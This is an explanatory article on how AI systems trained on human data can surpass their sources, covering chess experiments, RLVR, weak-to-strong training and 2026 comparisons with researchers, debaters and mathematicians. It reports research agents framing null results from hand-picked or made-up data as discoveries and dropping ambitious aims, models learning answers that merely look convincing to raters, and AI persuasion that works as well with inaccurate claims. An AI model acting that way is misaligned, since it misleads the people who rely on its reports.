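Zhang and colleagues tested this using a database of about a billion chess games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models had no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500, the rating Lichess gives new players.

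Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached ratings of around 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to evaluate the first model's moves and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

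Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect failed at 1,500 because the better players' moves were not varied enough. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' choices did become less varied as the rating cap rose. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle of each game, where nearly every position is unique. A model this small, playing without a board, might also have trouble getting far past 1,500 whatever games it learned from.

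The researchers found that low temperatures also helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. They caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Choosing between experts and combining them

Voting fails when most people share a misconception. A model may still learn the right answer if the people who understand a subject write most of the text about it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a model can outperform its sources:

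- Skill denoising is the averaging out of independent errors.
- Skill selection means following the cryptographer on cryptography and the lawyer on law.
- Skill generalisation means combining what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

They tested all three with a network of facts about invented people, places and things, so that the answers could not have come from other training data. Simulated experts, each with an incomplete or partly wrong version of the network, wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs, then had them complete sentences that stated the facts.

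In the denoising test, a model trained on 100 experts got more than 80% of the facts right even when each expert was wrong about 80% of them. This works because about 20 experts give the true answer to any question, while the other 80 spread their answers over many false ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a different level of knowledge of each. An expert who knew a fraction s of a topic wrote down a fact from it with this probability:

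α × s + (1 − α)

If α is 1, experts never write about topics they know nothing about. If α is 0.8, they write about such topics a fifth as often as about topics they have mastered. The researchers tried values of α between 0.8 and 1, with experts who knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy, and they were more accurate when the experts kept more closely to what they knew. Real writers don't always keep to what they know, and people repeating a popular misconception can produce far more text than the specialists who correct it.

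Skill generalisation was harder. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts, and also on 80,000 combined facts for which one expert knew both halves. They asked it questions whose halves came from different experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. It had memorised nearly all the single facts, so it usually failed even though it had stored both facts it needed.

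Letting the model write down the intermediate step, such as the author's name, raised its accuracy to more than 60%. The model then only had to recall one expert's fact and use it to look up another's. This is one reason models that write out their reasoning do better at questions that combine several fields.

### Predicting things that writers could not predict

People can record facts without being able to explain them. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. He spent years recording the positions of the planets but never discovered the laws behind their motion. Johannes Kepler later worked out those laws from Brahe's records.

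Suppose a developer trained a model to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal. Imitating his style would help it predict the words, but it would need some equivalent of Kepler's laws to predict the position of Mars accurately. Training would reward any parameter change that brought the model closer to those laws, even though no writer in the training text knew them.

The example shows that a model trained on human writing doesn't have to stop at the writers' level, but not that current training methods produce models that surpass it. A model can often predict well with a rough rule that works for the cases it has seen. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

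### A weaker teacher

A model can also outperform a single teacher whose answers contain mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one. They care about this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Zhang and colleagues list it as one of the cases in which a model outperforms whoever labelled its data.

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023. They measured how much of the difference in ability the student made up:

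share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. In the researchers' best-known result, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2 and performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. They had to add a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident when it disagreed with its teacher. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

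The student can do this because it already learned most of what it needs from other text, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. Random mistakes in those answers have no pattern that the student could easily learn, but it can learn a systematic mistake as readily as a correct rule. These experiments also used tasks that people could already do well, so GPT-4 had probably learned enough from human writing to produce the correct answers. The results might not carry over to tasks beyond human ability.

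### Search and self-play

A machine can also use a human method with far more computation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, considered possible moves, replies and further moves, much as its programmers did when they played. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means examining up to 1.8 billion positions. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so this would take it about nine seconds, while a person examining one a second would need nearly 60 years.

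Searching this far makes up for crude judgement. A rule that only counts the pieces on each side can't detect a threat to a queen, but a program that searches three moves further reaches a position where the queen has been captured. The programmers wrote the rules for judging positions, and the search made those rules far more useful to the machine than to the programmers.

The Go program AlphaGo started by learning from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat that version 100–0. It trained on its own searches and games against itself, so its opponent was always as good as it was. The rules of Go determined who won, so neither the opponent's strength nor the result depended on how well any person played.

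AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go in 2017. In chess, it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but it evaluated them so much better that it still far surpassed Stockfish.

Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. Even two players who move at random will finish a game, and one of them will win, so the program has a result to learn from immediately. A language model that chooses from 100,000 tokens, by contrast, can write 10^5,000 different thousand-token answers, almost all of them nonsense. If reinforcement learning started from random text, the model would hardly ever produce a success to learn from. Language models therefore start by imitating people, which restricts what they try afterwards.

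### Training on answers that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often tell whether an attempt has succeeded, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's program on a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these checks to train a model. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after their first stage of learning from text. The usual algorithm, GRPO, works as follows:

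1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

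If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so human skill doesn't directly limit what it can learn. A computer can check the prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, even if no person could have found them. But the model has to succeed sometimes. If all eight answers are wrong, they all have the average reward, so step 3 gives each one zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would produce a correct answer in only about one of every 125 groups of eight.

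### Does it add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Many researchers had assumed that RLVR would let language models discover new strategies, as self-play did in Go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. If RLVR adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model can't solve in any number of attempts.

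The table gives their results for a model with 7 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems that it had not seen in training:

| RLVR training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but reduced the number of problems it could solve when given 256 attempts at each. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the same original model solved 23 at least once. A version that other researchers had trained with RLVR solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. The researchers found a similar pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. They concluded that RLVR made the model more likely to choose reasoning it could already produce, and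 made some rarer solutions less likely.

By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its original version, however many attempts each was given.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that more attempts also allow more lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a model with 32 billion parameters did better after RLVR than before at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

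Rewarding a model for its final answer can also improve its reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts earn 0.64 more than this on average, and flawed ones earn 0.16 less, so training favours sound reasoning without anyone checking it.

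This reply weakens the evidence from contests but doesn't eliminate it. Yue and colleagues had read the original model's reasoning for some of the hardest problems it solved, and found at least one sound attempt for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, since a wrong program almost never passes all its tests.

### Combining old skills into new ones

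Other researchers looked for new abilities in small artificial tasks, where they could control what a model already knew. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate operations on strings of text and found that RLVR could then teach it to apply one operation to the result of another. They consider this a new skill. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, also argue that such training builds new strategies.

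*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by getting better at steps it can already do. This is plausible because small improvements at each step compound over a long solution. If a solution has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% a step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts. The two versions would appear to have different abilities, although the second has learned no new kind of step.

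Models did not learn to combine skills in every experiment. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RLVR greatly improved individual mathematical skills but seldom helped models solve problems that required two of them together. Accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve longer chains of problems if their earlier training had included some short chains. Without those examples, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the models could do every part separately.

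To explain the conflicting results, Qu (2026) proposes in *Primitives and Paths* that RLVR works when the model already succeeds occasionally. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 52907 into 29075 and then 59075.

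All three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. After RLVR, two still solved none, while the third, Gemma, solved 48% on a single attempt. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma could solve 6 of 2,000 before RLVR began, which was apparently enough for the training to work.

A few examples can provide such successes. After 100 examples of mixed problems, one of the two models that had failed to improve solved 6% on a single attempt, and RLVR then raised this to 45%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a similar approach on real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that a model could barely solve or not solve at all, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to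 them, and then applied RLVR. This raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point.

Qu's explanation fits these results well, though it comes from toy problems. Cai and colleagues' models needed help from a teacher, so their results don't show that a model can extend its abilities without one. Nearly all of this research used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because the training is expensive. The largest developers may get different results with longer training and more varied tasks.

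Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the trained model is limited by what the original model can do in many attempts, not by what people can do. The original model learned from far more text than anyone could read, and some of its rare successes may already be beyond any of the people who wrote that text. When GPT-6 Astra proved results about Erdős problems that had no known solution, it could not have copied the proofs from its training text. Making such successes common would be enough to surpass people in practice. Yue and colleagues' experiment left plenty of room for that, since the model solved 28% of the problems in one attempt after 450 steps of training, while the original could solve 69% in 256 attempts.

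### Where these methods stop working

Errors that most people share are a problem for any method based on imitation. If 60% of writers repeat the same false claim, a model at a temperature of 1 will repeat it about 60% of the time, and at a temperature near zero it will almost always repeat it. Lowering the temperature therefore makes shared mistakes more frequent, even though it removes scattered ones. More text doesn't help if it comes from people with the same misconception.

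RLVR avoids this problem only where a reliable check exists. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the method as limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. There is no quick test for whether a company's strategy is wise or a novel is good. *SARL* (2026) calls this the "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. However, well-organised reasoning can still start from a false assumption.

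Developers can also ask people to rate a model's answers and train it to get high ratings. Since judging work is often easier than producing it, the model may come to write better than its raters. But the ratings won't reward the model for avoiding mistakes that the raters don't notice, and it may learn to write answers that merely look convincing.

Skills missing from the training data are the hardest to acquire. Abreu and colleagues say their three categories don't cover the discovery of entirely new skills. In Qu's experiment, models that had learned only one of the two operations solved no mixed problems before or after RLVR. When they were given 300 examples of mixed problems before RLVR, they occasionally succeeded, and RLVR then raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%.

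Yue and colleagues suggest letting models act in an environment over many steps and learn from what happens, much as Samuel's draughts program learned from its games. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a few days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. To learn something new about cells or metals this way, a model would often have to wait for a laboratory to run an experiment.

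## Where have AI systems surpassed their developers so far, and where not?

By late November 2026, AI systems had beaten AI researchers at several well-defined tasks, out-argued champion debaters and helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They were still poor at running open-ended research projects on their own. Many of the figures come from the companies that sell the systems, so it matters who measured each result, as well as which people the system was compared with.

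### Against individual researchers

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against giving the 52-fold figure much weight, because it depends on how much room for improvement the original code left. Anthropic also doesn't say how much a person could speed up the code in a week. Even so, the model seems much better at this task than the kind of person who builds such models.

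Anthropic also set its agents to work on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's ceiling. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

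In a larger comparison, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. Each team worked on one fault at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

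Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven faults. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, or roughly $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' method was also the best of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

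The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero, however much it helped on the others. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark caused it and try again.

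The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so noise can't explain all of their success. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

### Against champion debaters

Independent researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, have measured how persuasive AI is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human. The AI's human opponents included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could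 win up to £1,000.

The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems shifted them by a further 4.6 points. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still shifted opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

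The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It replied with 294 words almost instantly, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted most of its persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In Bostrom's terms, the experiment showed superiority in speed but no sign of superiority in quality.

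The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so the results don't show how an AI would compare with a politician speaking in person.

### Against everyone who had tried

Mathematics is a harder test. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Probably no single mathematician could do as well across so many fields. But whoever writes a benchmark problem has to know the answer, so even a perfect score can't show that a system has surpassed all the specialists. Solving an open problem can show this, and Astra has solved some open Erdős problems.

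In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by September 2026. Between then and November, people working with AI announced results on three more.

The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese news report, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. That is 880,000 agent-hours, about what 420 full-time employees work in a year. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Noam Brown of OpenAI guessed that organising the agents as a team contributed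 less than 10% to the success. He gave more credit to the underlying model and its ability to work for a long time and explore many solutions at once.

The proof uses an external force to make the fluid's speed grow without limit. The official problem allows this, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved two of the official statements, C and D. Mathematicians care more about the case with no external force.

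The check in Lean also established less than it first seemed to. *Navier–Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the 166-page paper with the Lean code that was supposed to confirm it. The study found that the code often assumes stronger conditions than the matching steps in the paper, so the code does not guarantee that the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

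On 26 October OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its model had proved the first of the prize problem's two parts, that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the million lines of Lean code matched the problem. OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand".

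The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model supplied skilled labour that the field was short of, as one would expect many competent copies to do. Witten sees no comparable earlier work for the second part of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

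### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-verified of these results is also the most famous. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about where a certain function equals zero, which would determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

Volunteers needed about a day to check it. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certify that the proof is correct. They checked four things:

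- The library's statement of the hypothesis is the right one, which experts had already examined with care.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others, some written by outsiders in different programming languages.

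The third check rules out a proof of an easier theorem with the same name. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to the Hong Kong news report *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

This proof also gives direct evidence of how a system compares with a member of its developer's own staff. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach, steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

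So Claude went beyond what a specialist at Anthropic could do or even explain, but in a direction he had chosen. It is hard to tell how much that choice mattered. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed, though it found a new result about the same function. The comparison is only suggestive, since Alpöge may have used a better model and spent far longer on the problem.

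People might also have reached this result without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If the proof is correct, AI reached the result at about the same time as an unaided person. Few experts had expected a proof from either. Forecasters with strong track records had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of the year.

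Other recent results are less certain. On 20 November Alpöge also released a proof, written with the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, that a fluid can break down without outside force. According to Hindustan Times, the 79-page argument depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet published. In early October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Mathematicians expect to need years to work through them.

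### Research without an answer key

In the coding and mathematics tasks, agents could fail thousands of times and lose only computing time, because they had an automatic way to check their answers. Researchers usually have no such check, and have to decide what would count as an answer before they look for one.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, further credit for chips and full access to the web. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

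The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the authors' own, but their judgement was poor. They tested those ideas on small data sets that they had picked by hand or made up, found no effect, and presented this as a discovery. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

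Criticism from AI reviewers did not help much either. The agents regularly sent them drafts, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An agent can answer a reviewer without fixing anything, whereas a Lean check or a timing test rejects a bad attempt however the agent describes it.

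Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Developers have since released stronger models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

Anthropic's own data show a similar weakness. The company found 129 moments at which one of its researchers took a wrong turn while investigating a problem with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold for Mythos Preview,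 over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be wrong turns for its suggestions to be better more than half the time.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

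Outside AI research, it can be difficult to tell who led the work. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Scientists mostly use Claude for the later stages of research. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* describes Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis made up 34% of sessions in the Claude app and 28% of researchers' working time, while forming ideas and hypotheses made up 4% of sessions and 7% of working time. These figures measure what scientists choose to hand over, which may differ from what the model can do.

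### Against a whole AI company

An AI system would surpass the organisation that made it if it could build a better successor without that organisation's staff. No developer claims this yet. The nearest evidence is how much faster AI makes a company that still has its researchers, and for Anthropic the answer depends heavily on what one measures:

| Measure | Increase | Where the figure comes from |
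|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | about 4 times | Median estimate of 130 research staff |
| Working speed with the latest model, October 2026 | up to 12 times | Informal staff polls |
| Pace at which its models improve, October 2026 | 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's index of benchmarks |

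Anthropic says that the 8 almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, and that staff probably overestimated their output in March. The last row comes closest to measuring progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its report in November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine news report, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the gain to the use of AI in research, but says this figure is very uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

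Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how engineers can produce 8 times as much code while progress does not even double. If a share a of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

If half of the work becomes 8 times as fast, the whole becomes 1.8 times as fast. If that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast. The other half might be choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and checking the results. Anthropic has already found that its staff's ability to review code limits how much of Claude's code it can use.

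The share of work that AI does can rise much faster than the pace of research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, the kind at which AI improves fastest, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would help others speed up too. By his summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet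 make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could increase further. METR saw signs that AI working without help might soon play a larger part.
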